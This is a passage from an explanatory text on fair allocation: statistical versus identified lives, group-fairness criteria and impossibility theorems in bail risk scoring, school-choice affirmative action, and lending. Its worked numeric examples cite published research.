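Oregon faced this problem in 1987, when its legislature stopped paying for most organ and bone marrow transplants for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The legislature had calculated that the money for about 30 transplants could provide prenatal care for about 1,500 women. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukemia, died while his family was raising money for a transplant. His death was national news, but a baby who survived because of the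 prenatal care would have had no way of knowing it.

One argument for giving identified people more weight is that they have more at stake. Suppose the same sum can either save one patient who will otherwise certainly die, or fund a screening program that cuts the risk of death for 100,000 people from 5 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Screening saves two lives on average. But each person denied screening loses only a 2-in-100,000 chance of being saved, while the patient would lose everything. If a planner should compare people's claims one against one, as under max-min fairness, the patient comes first.

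The reply is that two of the 100,000 will die who would otherwise have lived, and each will lose as much as the patient would. The risk looks thinly spread only because nobody knows who the two are. If the authority learned their names, the patient's claim would no longer be the largest, although nobody's prospects would have changed.

The law professor Charles Fried discussed a mine where the owner can spend money on safety or on rescuing trapped miners. Suppose a million dollars would save three lives over the years if spent on ventilation, but only one if spent on a rescue. Before anyone goes down the shaft, every miner, including the one who will later be trapped, has reason to prefer ventilation because it lowers their own risk of dying. This is Harsanyi's argument for the total in a different setting. It is most persuasive when everyone faces the same risk, and weaker if the trapped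 miner always worked the most dangerous seam or if the money for prevention would go to people in another town.

People who would still rescue the miner often appeal to relationships. They argue that a doctor has duties to the patient in the room that nobody has to people known only as statistics, and that a community damages something its members value if it leaves a trapped miner to die. This may well be true of doctors, but it is harder to apply to an agency such as NICE, whose job is to serve all patients, including those it can't name. People do take comfort from knowing that others would try to rescue them, but a planner can count that comfort as a benefit and check whether it outweighs two extra deaths.

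A cautious planner might also discount the displaced QALYs because they are estimated with a statistical model, whereas the drug's benefit is measured in a clinical trial. Some discount is reasonable. But in the worked case, even the most favorable figure, £35,000, leaves 80 QALYs displaced for 50 gained, so the planner would have to discount the displaced QALYs by more than a third to break even.

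A rule that favors identified people also gives an advantage to patients whose cases get publicity. England's Cancer Drugs Fund came close to such a rule. From 2010 to 2016 it spent about £1.27 billion on cancer drugs, many of which NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues reported in 2017 that only 18 of the 47 uses they examined had evidence of longer survival, with a median gain of about three months. At £15,000 per QALY, the money could have bought about 85,000 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS.

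NICE has declined to adopt a general "rule of rescue" for identified patients because other people would then miss out on care. Its severity weight is instead based on the idea that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is very ill. This is Parfit's priority view, which gives a very ill patient the same weight whether or not anyone knows their name.

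## Equal treatment of groups in decisions based on risk

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial weighs the harm of detention to the defendant, such as the loss of a job or a home, against the risk of a violent crime whose victim can't be identified in advance. Many American courts consult a statistical estimate of this risk, and the estimates are often higher on average for one racial group than for another. When they are, a court usually can't both treat equally risky people alike and equalize a rate, such as the detention rate, across groups.

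### One threshold for everyone

Suppose a city has 80 jail places and 200 defendants awaiting trial, 100 from each of two districts, Harbor and Hill. The court estimates each defendant's risk, meaning the chance that they would commit a violent crime if released.

| Estimated risk | Defendants from Harbor | Defendants from Hill |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40 | 24 |
| 50% | 10 | 6 |
| 30% | 50 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 60 |

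The estimates are accurate in both districts, so half of the people with an estimated risk of 50 percent would offend, wherever they live. Of the 100 defendants in each district, 50 in Harbor and 30 in Hill would offend, so the base rates are 50 and 30 percent.

The court prevents the most crime by detaining everyone whose risk is 50 percent or above. This fills the jail with 50 people from Harbor and 30 from Hill, and prevents 56 of the 80 crimes. Any other choice of 80 people would detain someone at lower risk than someone it released, and swapping them would prevent more crime on average. Without a fairness constraint, the best policy is therefore one threshold for all defendants, whatever their district.

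Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, reach the same rule without a fixed number of places. They give detention a cost *c*, measured in crimes. Detaining someone with risk *p* then has an expected value of *p* − *c*, so the court should detain everyone whose risk is above *c*. If the court considers one crime as bad as detaining two people, *c* is 0.5. They also prove that the two versions are equivalent, since every limit on places corresponds to some value of *c*, the shadow price of a place. In the example, any *c* between 0.3 and 0.5 leads to the same 80 detentions.

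### Parity between groups

Each defendant falls into one of four categories. A true positive (TP) is a person the court detains who would have offended if released, and a false positive (FP) is a detained person who would not have. A false negative (FN) is a person the court releases who offends, and a true negative (TN) is a released person who does not. The group parity criteria require that some rate calculated from the number of people in these categories be equal across groups.

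| Rate | Calculation | Harbor, one threshold | Hill, one threshold | Harbor, equal detention | Hill, equal detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detention rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 30% | 13% | 20% | 23% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 30% | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 70% | 70% | 75% | 60% |

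Demographic parity requires equal detention rates across groups. Equal error rates means equal false positive and false negative rates, though some researchers require only equal false positive rates. Equal predictive value means that the same share of detained people in each group would have offended. Calibration applies to the risk estimates instead of the decisions, and requires that among people with the same estimate, the same share would offend in each group. Calibrated estimates do not guarantee equal predictive values. The single threshold gives a predictive value of 70 percent in both districts only because, in each district, four-fifths of the people above it have a 75 percent risk of offending.

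To reach demographic parity with 80 places, the court has to detain 40 people from each district. The best thresholds are a risk of 75 percent in Harbor and 30 percent in Hill. The court then releases ten Harbor defendants with a 50 percent risk and detains ten Hill defendants with a 30 percent risk in their place. This prevents 54 crimes instead of 56, so the price of fairness is 3.6 percent. Equalizing false positive rates requires replacing nearly as many Harbor defendants with Hill defendants, between eight and nine.

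Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that under either demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule sets a separate risk threshold for each group. Demographic parity requires the court to detain the same share of each group, so it should detain the riskiest people in each. For equal false positive rates, suppose a court detains ten people with a 30 percent risk of offending and releases 28 people from the same group with a 75 percent risk. Seven people in each set would not have offended. Detaining the 28 instead of the ten therefore leaves the false positive rate unchanged and detains 18 more people who would have offended. The two groups' thresholds are equal only if their risk distributions happen to let a single threshold satisfy the constraint.

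*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends this result to partial parity and many other criteria. Whatever technique a designer uses, the best trade-offs between the decision maker's goal and fairness come from setting a threshold for each group. One algorithm they trained without information on people's group still arrived at group-specific thresholds, because other data can reveal the group. Under some criteria, the best rule favors people with a lower chance of success. For example, a lender that needs equal repayment rates among its borrowers in two groups can get them by rejecting the safest applicants in one group.

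### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk score had the same predictive value for both groups. Both statements could be true because ProPublica was comparing false positive rates and Northpointe was comparing predictive values.

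Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that they almost had to be. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and write FPR and FNR for the two error rates and PPV for the predictive value. The group has *pN* people who would offend, and the court detains a share 1 − FNR of them. These true positives make up a share PPV of everyone detained, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each of them. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would not offend gives

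FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

With a predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3, a base rate of 50 percent gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.43 × 0.7, or 30 percent. A base rate of 30 percent gives 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.7, or about 13 percent. These are the rates for Harbor and Hill under the single threshold. If two groups have the same predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, only *p*/(1 − *p*) differs, so their false positive rates must differ unless the predictive value is 100 percent, which means there are no false positives. In Chouldechova's data the base rates were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

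*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) computes error rates for a calibrated score applied to two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. When both groups share a threshold, the one with the higher base rate always has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, so the gap does not depend on a badly chosen cutoff.

A court can choose which equality to give up. To bring Harbor's false positive rate down to Hill's 13 percent while keeping the predictive value at 70 percent, it would have to release 70 percent of the Harbor defendants who would offend, up from 30 percent. Chouldechova found a similar figure for black defendants in Broward County. The court could instead let Hill's false positive rate rise to 30 percent, but then half the people it detained from Hill would not have offended. Chouldechova thinks giving up equal predictive values may be best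 in at least some cases, because allowing a small difference in them makes a wide range of error rates possible.

Defendants who would not have offended bear the penalty for false positives, so the false positive rate matters to them. If a high-risk label adds a year in jail, such defendants from Harbor spend on average two months longer there than those from Hill (12 months times the 17-point gap in false positive rates). In Broward County, the odds of a high-risk score for a defendant who did not reoffend were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The odds were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and the severity of the charge.

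### The theorem for risk scores

COMPAS gives judges a score, not a decision. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores, with three conditions:

- the score is calibrated in each group,
- people who would offend have the same average score in each group,
- people who would not offend have the same average score in each group.

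All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect, so that every score is 0 or 100 percent.

A short proof uses averages. Call the average score of people who would offend *x* and the average score of the others *y*, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. Rearranging gives

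*y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*).

The left side is the same for both groups, so *p* must be too, unless *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. If base rates are equal, a court can meet the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but that score doesn't distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that if the three conditions hold approximately, then either prediction is approximately perfect or the base rates are approximately equal.

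In the example, Harbor defendants who would not offend have an average score of 41 percent, compared with 19 percent for those in Hill. The averages for defendants who would offend are much closer, at 59 percent in Harbor and 55 percent in Hill.

Several papers from 2026 examine how much room the theorems leave. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace the all-or-nothing conditions with amounts. If a score is accurate for the population as a whole, they show that

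imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × gap in group shares.

Imbalance is the difference between groups in the scores of people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the difference in outcomes of people with the same score. Both are weighted by how many people are involved and how mixed the groups are. The last term is one group's share of all offenders minus its share of all non-offenders. Harbor's shares are 62.5 and 41.7 percent and the mean squared error is 0.17, so the total is 0.035. All of this is imbalance, about nine-tenths of it among people who would not offend. A change that doesn't affect accuracy can only move unfairness from one form to another, while a less accurate score increases the total. Unfairness in opposite directions cancels in the sum, so a total of zero doesn't show that a score is fair.

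*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the impossibility results from particular combinations of fairness criteria to every finite checklist. It also shows that when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about people's group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, leaves the data useless for prediction.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people change their behavior in response to the decision rule, a designer can find rules with equal error rates and equal predictive values across groups. By Chouldechova's identity, this works only if the rule equalizes the groups' base rates. The identity doesn't determine which group's rate changes, so a rule could equalize them by deterring fewer people in the group that offends less.

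### What parity cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 3,377 defendants to estimate the losses from requiring parity. They built a risk model that did not use race and predicted slightly better than COMPAS. They set every rule to detain 30 percent of defendants.

| Constraint | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low-risk |
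|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates for similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low-risk" here means that the person would go free under a single threshold, which is the baseline for comparison. But the single threshold also detained black defendants at a higher rate, 40 percent compared with 18 percent of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32 percent of black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

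The study doesn't divide the costs by race, but for the first two constraints the thresholds imply who bears them. With the number of detainees fixed, the court must raise the threshold for black defendants and lower it for white defendants. The additional low-risk people in jail are therefore white, and the additional high-risk people who go free are black. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give an example in which the best single threshold is 25 percent and equal false positive rates require 17 percent for one group and 31 for the other. (They print the lower figure for black defendants, but their conclusion that white defendants face too strict a threshold requires the opposite.)

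Most violent crime is committed by people the victim knows, and mostly within the same racial group, so Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that black communities would suffer most of the added crime. They argue that parity can therefore leave both groups worse off. This happens in the two districts if crimes harm only the offender's own district and everyone considers a detention as bad as 0.4 crimes. Under demographic parity, Harbor has ten fewer people in jail, which is as good as preventing 4 crimes, but suffers 5 more crimes. Hill suffers 3 fewer crimes but has ten more people in jail, which is as bad as 4 more crimes. Each district loses the equivalent of one crime.

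People in Harbor might object that 0.4 is too low, since someone jailed for a few weeks can lose a job, a home or custody of a child. At 0.6, Harbor would gain from parity, but the court should instead raise the threshold to 60 percent in both districts, which would free the same ten people in Harbor without jailing anyone extra in Hill. Separate thresholds are easier to defend if detention does more harm in one group than in the other, a possibility that Corbett-Davies and Goel accept. Separate thresholds would also face a legal obstacle in the United States, where courts apply their strictest standard of review to government decisions that classify people by race, because a black defendant could go free while an equally risky white defendant stayed in jail.

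### Rates that mislead

Error rates depend on who is in the group as well as on how the court treats people. Suppose the police begin arresting people in Harbor for minor drug offenses and bring in 50 more defendants with a risk of 10 percent, all of whom the court releases. Harbor's false positive rate falls from 30 to 16 percent because 45 of the new defendants would not offend. The same people are in jail as before, and 50 others now have an arrest record. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The rates are averages over everyone above or below the threshold, but whether the court applies the same standard depends on how it treats people close to the threshold.

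Calibration can mislead too. If the court scored Hill's defendants by address alone, it would give each of them 30 percent. The score would be calibrated, and the court would release all of them, including the 24 whose risk is 75 percent. In a similar practice known as redlining, American banks once judged applicants by neighborhood, which let them refuse loans to creditworthy people in poor areas.

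Leaving group membership out of the risk estimate does not guarantee fairness either. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who relied on the scores would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

### Causal criteria

A comparison of rates doesn't explain why the groups differ, so some researchers define fairness in terms of cause and effect. Counterfactual fairness requires a person's chance of a favorable decision to be the same as it would have been if they had belonged to another group and their life had differed accordingly. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university whose female applicants score lower on an entrance exam because of barriers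 in early schooling. Demographic parity would correct this only for women as a group, whereas counterfactual fairness compares each woman's chance of admission with the chance she would have had as a man. A narrower version, path-specific fairness, blocks only some effects of group membership. For example, a college might let race affect admission through academic preparation but not through access to test coaching.

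Other causal criteria concern the outcomes a decision would lead to. For example, counterfactual equalized odds requires a college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among applicants who would not.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that criteria of both kinds almost always lead to Pareto-dominated policies. For nearly every possible population, there is another policy that everyone who wants more graduates and a more diverse student body would prefer.

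Suppose a college has 75 places. In the majority group, 50 applicants have an 80 percent chance of graduating and 50 have a 40 percent chance. In the minority group, 25 have an 80 percent chance and 75 have a 40 percent chance.

| Policy | Majority, 80% | Majority, 40% | Minority, 80% | Minority, 40% | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under counterfactual equalized odds | 35 | 4 | 25 | 11 | 54 |
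| Alternative | 37 | 0 | 25 | 13 | 54.8 |

The first policy admits about 49 percent of the future graduates in each group and 23 percent of the applicants who would not graduate. To reach that 23 percent in the majority group, the college has to admit four applicants with a 40 percent chance of graduating while it rejects 15 with an 80 percent chance. The alternative produces more graduates and admits two more minority students. Under one prominent causal definition of fairness, the result is more extreme, and the college must give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications. In the expanded 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about parity criteria.

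The theorem covers people who care about graduates and diversity, but not those who think it wrong in itself for race to affect a decision. Like Kaplow and Shavell's theorem, it shows that following such a principle can mean giving up other things people value, in this case graduates or diversity. People who hold the principle may accept that loss.

Another difficulty with causal criteria is that nobody can say exactly what changing a person's race would mean. Some experiments avoid the question by changing only what the decision maker sees, such as the name on an application. Causal criteria can also imply demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), which examines a famous dataset on sex and admission to university departments, proves that counterfactual fairness does so in a model without hidden common causes.

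### Biased records

The cost estimates so far assume that the records are accurate. Chouldechova points out that courts observe arrests, not offenses, and that American police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes reported in 2015. If officers patrol one district more heavily, its residents look riskier relative to everyone else than they really are.

Suppose the police in Hill miss so many offenders that the ten defendants scored at 30 percent really have a 60 percent risk. Detaining them instead of the ten from Harbor at 50 percent then prevents one more crime than the single threshold would, rather than the two fewer expected from the scores. The constraint raises the true total of crimes prevented, just as the floor for town B raised the true total benefit when the health authority had overestimated the benefit of nursing hours in town A.

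Researchers dispute whether this explains the conflict in general. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), some attribute the trade-off to real differences between groups, and others to records biased against the disadvantaged group. The paper adds that the trade-off can also arise because researchers test rules on a population that never changes, and that it may not last once a rule is in use.

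Supporters of the single threshold reply that bias is smaller for serious crimes. The racial mix of people arrested for violent offenses is in line with what victims report. Parity is also a crude correction. If Hill's ten defendants had a true risk of 36 percent instead of 60, the single threshold would still be right to release them, but demographic parity would detain them. A court that can estimate the bias does better to correct the scores than to impose parity. If it can't, parity may be defensible as a guess that the groups are really alike. That assumption should be stated openly because the cost calculation depends on it.

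### Criteria for different decisions

The impossibility theorems matter less if only some of the criteria are relevant to a given decision. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, suggest looking at false negatives when a program offers help, because the people it misses lose out, and at false positives when a decision punishes. Either type of error can matter for the same score, depending on how it is used. A tool used in the American federal courts identifies high-risk offenders partly to give them more support, so a high score can be an advantage. Chouldechova considers demographic parity suitable for hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

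This approach works better for decisions about who gets help than for decisions about bail. In bail decisions, a false positive harms the defendant and a false negative harms a victim, so both errors matter. Error rates also don't measure how severe the harm is, so one night in jail and six months in jail each count as one false positive.

Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose choosing decisions by their benefit to each person, using a criterion such as α-fairness, instead of equalizing rates across groups. A bank would estimate what a mortgage is worth to each applicant, given the risk of default, and give more weight to applicants who are worse off. The bank would not have to decide which groups to protect, and Chen and Hooker found that this approach can also reduce the gaps between groups. But it offers no guarantee to any group, and the bank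 has to estimate benefits that it could otherwise ignore.

### How large the loss is

Each exchange raises the expected number of crimes by the difference in risk between the person released and the person detained in their place, which is 20 percentage points in the example. If the groups' thresholds were 2 points apart, the same ten exchanges would add 0.2 expected crimes instead of 2.

Rodolfa and colleagues found losses in accuracy too small to detect in four programs with limited places: a Kansas county's mental health outreach, which could serve 500 people at risk of going to jail; housing inspections in San Jose; support for students likely to drop out in El Salvador; and a hypothetical program to help teachers raise money for classroom projects. The original models reached a larger share of the people in need in one group than in another. In Kansas, the share was 40 to 100 percent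 higher for white people than for black people. Group-specific thresholds, set on earlier data and tested on later data, nearly removed that gap. In all four programs, the share of selected people who were actually in need changed by less than one percentage point.

Part of the contrast with Broward County comes from the units used. In the example of the two districts, demographic parity leads to two more crimes by released defendants. Those two crimes can be reported as an 8 percent increase, from 24 to 26, or as a drop of 2.5 points in the predictive value for all 80 detainees, from 70 to 67.5 percent.

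The loss in accuracy also depends on capacity. In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) hold the number of people selected fixed and show that fairness constraints can't reduce overall accuracy by more than the share of people selected. A program with room for 2 percent of the population can therefore lose at most 2 percentage points of accuracy. The loss also tends to be small when there is room for nearly everyone, and largest in between. This limit doesn't explain the Kansas result, because it barely constrains the share of selected people who are in need when places are few.

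In studies from 2026, the accuracy lost by making models fairer varied even on the same data. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), one method reduced the gap in error rates on the COMPAS data from 24 to 15 points and lowered accuracy only from 68.1 to 67.4 percent. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) found that some improvements in fairness on COMPAS lowered accuracy by nearly a third, while halving the unfairness in the Adult dataset lowered it by about 2 percent. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) removed about 96 percent of the gap in selection rates from each of three models of the same data. One model lost 1 point of accuracy, and the others lost 15 and 16. In another test, a model lost nearly 8 points and the gap grew.

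Differences this large between methods suggest that many reported losses depend more on the method than on the conflict itself. Wilms and Heitz's frontier shows the smallest possible loss, and reaching it may require a separate threshold for each group. In an example in *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), a decision maker using separate thresholds kept about 98 percent of the highest possible utility while favoring the worse-off group. When the same rule had to apply to every group, the decision maker could not bring the groups close to equality without a substantial loss.

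Better information can improve outcomes for everyone. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, cites cases where researchers improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or correcting bias in existing data. Suppose the court in the example could find out which 15 of the 50 Harbor defendants at 30 percent would offend. It would detain those 15 and release 15 of the 16 people at 50 percent. It would prevent between 63 and 64 crimes instead of 56, and the false positive rate would fall from 30 to about 21 percent in Harbor and from 13 to about 9 percent in Hill.

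## Constraints that harm the people they are meant to help

Nobody reacts to the court's rule in the bail example, but other constraints do set off reactions. A student rejected by one school applies to another and may take someone else's place there. A borrower who defaults has a lower credit score the next year. A bank under a fairness rule looks for the cheapest way to comply. Each of these reactions can make a constraint harm the group it is meant to help.

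### Caps on majority students

Many cities ask families to rank the public schools they want, and a central office assigns the places using each school's priorities, such as exam scores. A standard method is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962:

1. Every student applies to their first choice.
2. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
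3. Rejected students apply to their next choice. Each school compares the new applicants with those it is holding, and again keeps the ones with the highest priority.
4. The process ends when no school rejects anyone.

The result is stable, which means that no student would rather be at a school that has an empty seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. Every student likes it at least as well as any other stable assignment, and none can gain by misreporting their preferences.

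A city that wants more minority students at popular schools can cap the number of majority students at each one. (In this research, "minority" means whichever group the policy favors.) But Kojima (2012) proved in *School choice* that in some situations such a policy hurts every minority student, whichever stable method the city uses to assign students. A small example from Pápai's 2023 lecture *Axiomatic Affirmative Action Design in School Choice* shows how. Three schools have one seat each. Ann and Ben are majority students, and Maya is the only minority student.

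| Student | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ash | none |
| Ben | Birch | Cedar |
| Maya | Ash | Cedar |

Ann has priority over Maya at Ash, and Ben has priority over Maya at Cedar. Without a cap, Ann goes to Ash, Ben goes to Birch, and Maya goes to Cedar after Ash rejects her. If the city bars Birch from taking majority students, Ben applies to Cedar instead and displaces Maya, who is left with no place. The seat at Birch stays empty because Maya never wanted it. Ben and Maya are worse off and nobody gains, so the new assignment is Pareto-dominated by the original one.

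Empty seats of this kind have occurred in practice. A parent in Louisville, Kentucky, sued the school district for refusing a child a place at a school that had room. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-based school assignment there and in Seattle. *Effective affirmative action in school choice* (Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim, 2013) reports simulations in which caps sometimes left up to a quarter of minority students and 55 percent of majority students worse off.

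### Reserved seats

Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim propose reserving seats instead. Minority applicants have first claim on a school's reserved seats, but if too few apply, majority students can have the rest. Reserving the seat at Birch would change nothing in the example, since Ben would still get it and Maya would keep her place at Cedar. Hafalir et al. prove that under deferred acceptance, reserving the seats that a cap would close to majority students never leaves any student worse off than the cap would.

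*On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice* (Liu, 2021) shows that the two policies give the same result if each school with reserved seats is the first choice of at least as many minority students as it has reserved seats. The waste therefore comes from reserving seats at schools that few minority students want.

Reserved seats can still harm the students they are meant to help. In another example from Hafalir and colleagues, Ben is the only majority student, Maya and Nia are minority students, and every school ranks Ben first, Maya second and Nia third. Ben ranks the schools Ash, Cedar, Birch. Maya ranks them Cedar, Ash, Birch, and Nia ranks them Ash, Birch, Cedar.

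| Rule | Ben | Maya | Nia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserved seats | Ash (1st choice) | Cedar (1st) | Birch (2nd) |
| Ash reserved | Cedar (2nd) | Ash (2nd) | Birch (2nd) |
| All three schools reserved | Birch (3rd) | Cedar (1st) | Ash (1st) |
| Ash reserved, with permanent acceptance | Cedar (2nd) | Birch (3rd) | Ash (1st) |

When Ash reserves its seat, Nia takes it from Ben. Ben then takes Maya's seat at Cedar, Maya takes Nia's seat at Ash, and Nia ends up at Birch, where she would have been without the reservation. Ben and Maya are both worse off. They would like to swap places, but then Ash's reserved seat would go to Ben although Nia wants it, and the assignment would not be stable. Giving Maya and Nia higher priority at Ash causes the same chain of displacements, so a bonus on an entrance exam can do the same harm.

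Hafalir and colleagues can guarantee only that at least one minority student does as well with the reserve as without it. In the example, that student is Nia, who gains nothing. But in the paper's simulations, about 50 times as many minority students gained from reserves as lost. No minority student does worse if every school reserves at least as many seats as it would have given to minority students without reserves. In the example, that means reserving Cedar and Birch too, which gives Maya and Nia their first choices and leaves Ben with his third. A city doesn't know in advance how many seats each school would need to reserve. Hafalir and colleagues suggest estimating this from past years, because families could manipulate a calculation based on their current lists.

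Pápai and Muntasir Chaudhury proposed another remedy in 2023, in which a minority student who gets a reserved seat keeps it permanently. This guarantees that if a larger reserve affects minority students, at least one of them gains. In the example, Nia gets Ash, but Maya falls to her third choice even though she has priority over Nia at Ash. Maya could have had Ash by listing it first, so the remedy gives families a reason to misstate their preferences.

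Liu's analysis of large systems suggests that such chains are rare when there are many schools and few reserved seats, because a displaced student usually finds a place without displacing anyone else. The result assumes that students list only a few schools, that there are spare seats overall, and that no school is vastly more popular than the rest. Escobar and Huerta (2021), in *School choice and segregation*, report field evidence that reserves reduced school segregation and gave more students their first choice, but left more students unassigned.

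### Chicago's exam schools

Thousands of applicants compete for seats at a few selective high schools in Chicago. The city had been under a federal desegregation decree since 1980, and these schools used racial quotas through 2009. The system that replaced the quotas does not consider race. According to Education Week (2019), the city ranked its census tracts by household income, parents' education, home ownership, single-parent households and language spoken at home, and grouped them into four tiers. In the first year, 40 percent of seats went to the applicants with the highest scores, and the other 60 percent went in equal parts to the top scorers in each tier. The city later changed the split to 30 and 70 percent.

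Ellison and Pathak (2021), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, compared this plan with rules that consider race directly. Both lower the average entry score because they admit some applicants ahead of others with higher scores. They found that a race-based rule could have avoided about three-quarters of the drop at the top schools.

A made-up school with six seats shows why the difference can be so large. These are the applicants' scores:

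| Applicants | Richer neighborhood | Poorer neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99, 98, 97, 96, 95 | 93, 91 |
| Minority | 94 | 92, 90 |

If the school considers only scores, it admits the six applicants from the richer neighborhood. Their average score is 96.5, and one of them is a minority student. Suppose the school wants to admit two minority students. If it can consider race, it replaces the majority student who scored 95 with the minority student who scored 92, and the average falls to 96.

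If the school can consider only neighborhoods, reserving one seat for the poorer one replaces the minority student who scored 94 with the majority student who scored 93, leaving the school with no minority students. The school has to reserve four seats to admit two minority students, and the average score falls to 93.8. The four applicants who lose their places scored 97, 96, 95 and 94, and the last of them is a minority student. Two of the four who replace them are majority students.

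The neighborhood rule is less efficient because it favors everyone in an area, including people the school didn't intend to help, and penalizes those it did intend to help who live elsewhere. In Chicago, a minority or low-income student from a well-off tract competes in the top tier. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Less Qualified and Less Diverse*, the plan did not increase the number of low-income students.

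The effect on racial diversity was also limited. *Chicago's Experiment in Achieving Diversity in Elite Public Schools*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the minority share at Walter Payton was 37 percent under the tiers. Even if Payton and Northside, the two most selective schools, had filled every seat through the tiers, neither would have reached 50 percent. A race-based plan would have reached 50 percent with an average score of 98 out of 100. Axios' *Top CPS high schools don't reflect district racial demographics* (2024) found that black, Latino and low-income students were still underrepresented at the city's top five selective schools.

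Most of the loss in entry scores therefore comes from a second constraint, the ban on considering race. In an earlier version of the paper, Ellison and Pathak (2016) concluded that no race-neutral policy they examined could restore the old minority shares without a substantial loss.

It is unclear how much learning the lower entry scores represent. The UChicago Consortium (2018), a research group that studies the city's schools, found that on a variety of academic measures, students who just miss the cutoff do as well as or better than similar students who get in. *Choice and Consequence* (Angrist, Pathak and Zárate, 2019) compared applicants on either side of the cutoffs and found that attending an exam school did not improve reading scores and lowered math scores for students the tiers favored.

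Angrist and colleagues attribute this loss to the good charter schools that many applicants would otherwise have attended. Critics of affirmative action might instead take it as evidence that the policy puts students in schools that are too hard for them, but the results were similar for applicants who were unlikely to benefit from the tiers. If Angrist and colleagues are right, gaining or losing a reserved seat may have little effect on a student's test scores. Test scores leave out other things a famous school may offer, such as contacts and a better chance with employers.

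### Loans that lower credit scores

A loan that a bank makes to meet a fairness constraint can also leave the borrower worse off. Lydia Liu and colleagues modeled this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it by more. With a rise of 75 points and a fall of 150, a loan to someone who repays with probability *p* changes their score on average by

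75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150.

This is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds.

Suppose a bank earns $100 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $400 on each default, so it breaks even at a repayment chance of 80 percent. The disadvantaged group has 100 members:

| Chance of repayment | People | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|---|
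| 90% | 20 | $50 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 20 | −$50 | +7.5 |
| 60% | 20 | −$100 | −15 |
| 40% | 40 | −$200 | −60 |

In the advantaged group, 80 percent of members have a 95 percent chance of repaying and are worth $75 each to the bank. The other 20 percent have a 40 percent chance of repaying. Without a constraint, the bank lends to 80 percent of the advantaged group and 20 percent of the disadvantaged group, and the disadvantaged group's average score rises by 10.5 points.

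Now a regulator requires equal approval rates. The bank can refuse good customers in the advantaged group, at a cost of $75 each, or lend to people in the disadvantaged group who will probably cost it money. The cheaper option depends on the sizes of the groups, since one percentage point of a larger group contains more customers.

| Size of the advantaged group | Approval rate for both groups | Average change in the disadvantaged group's score |
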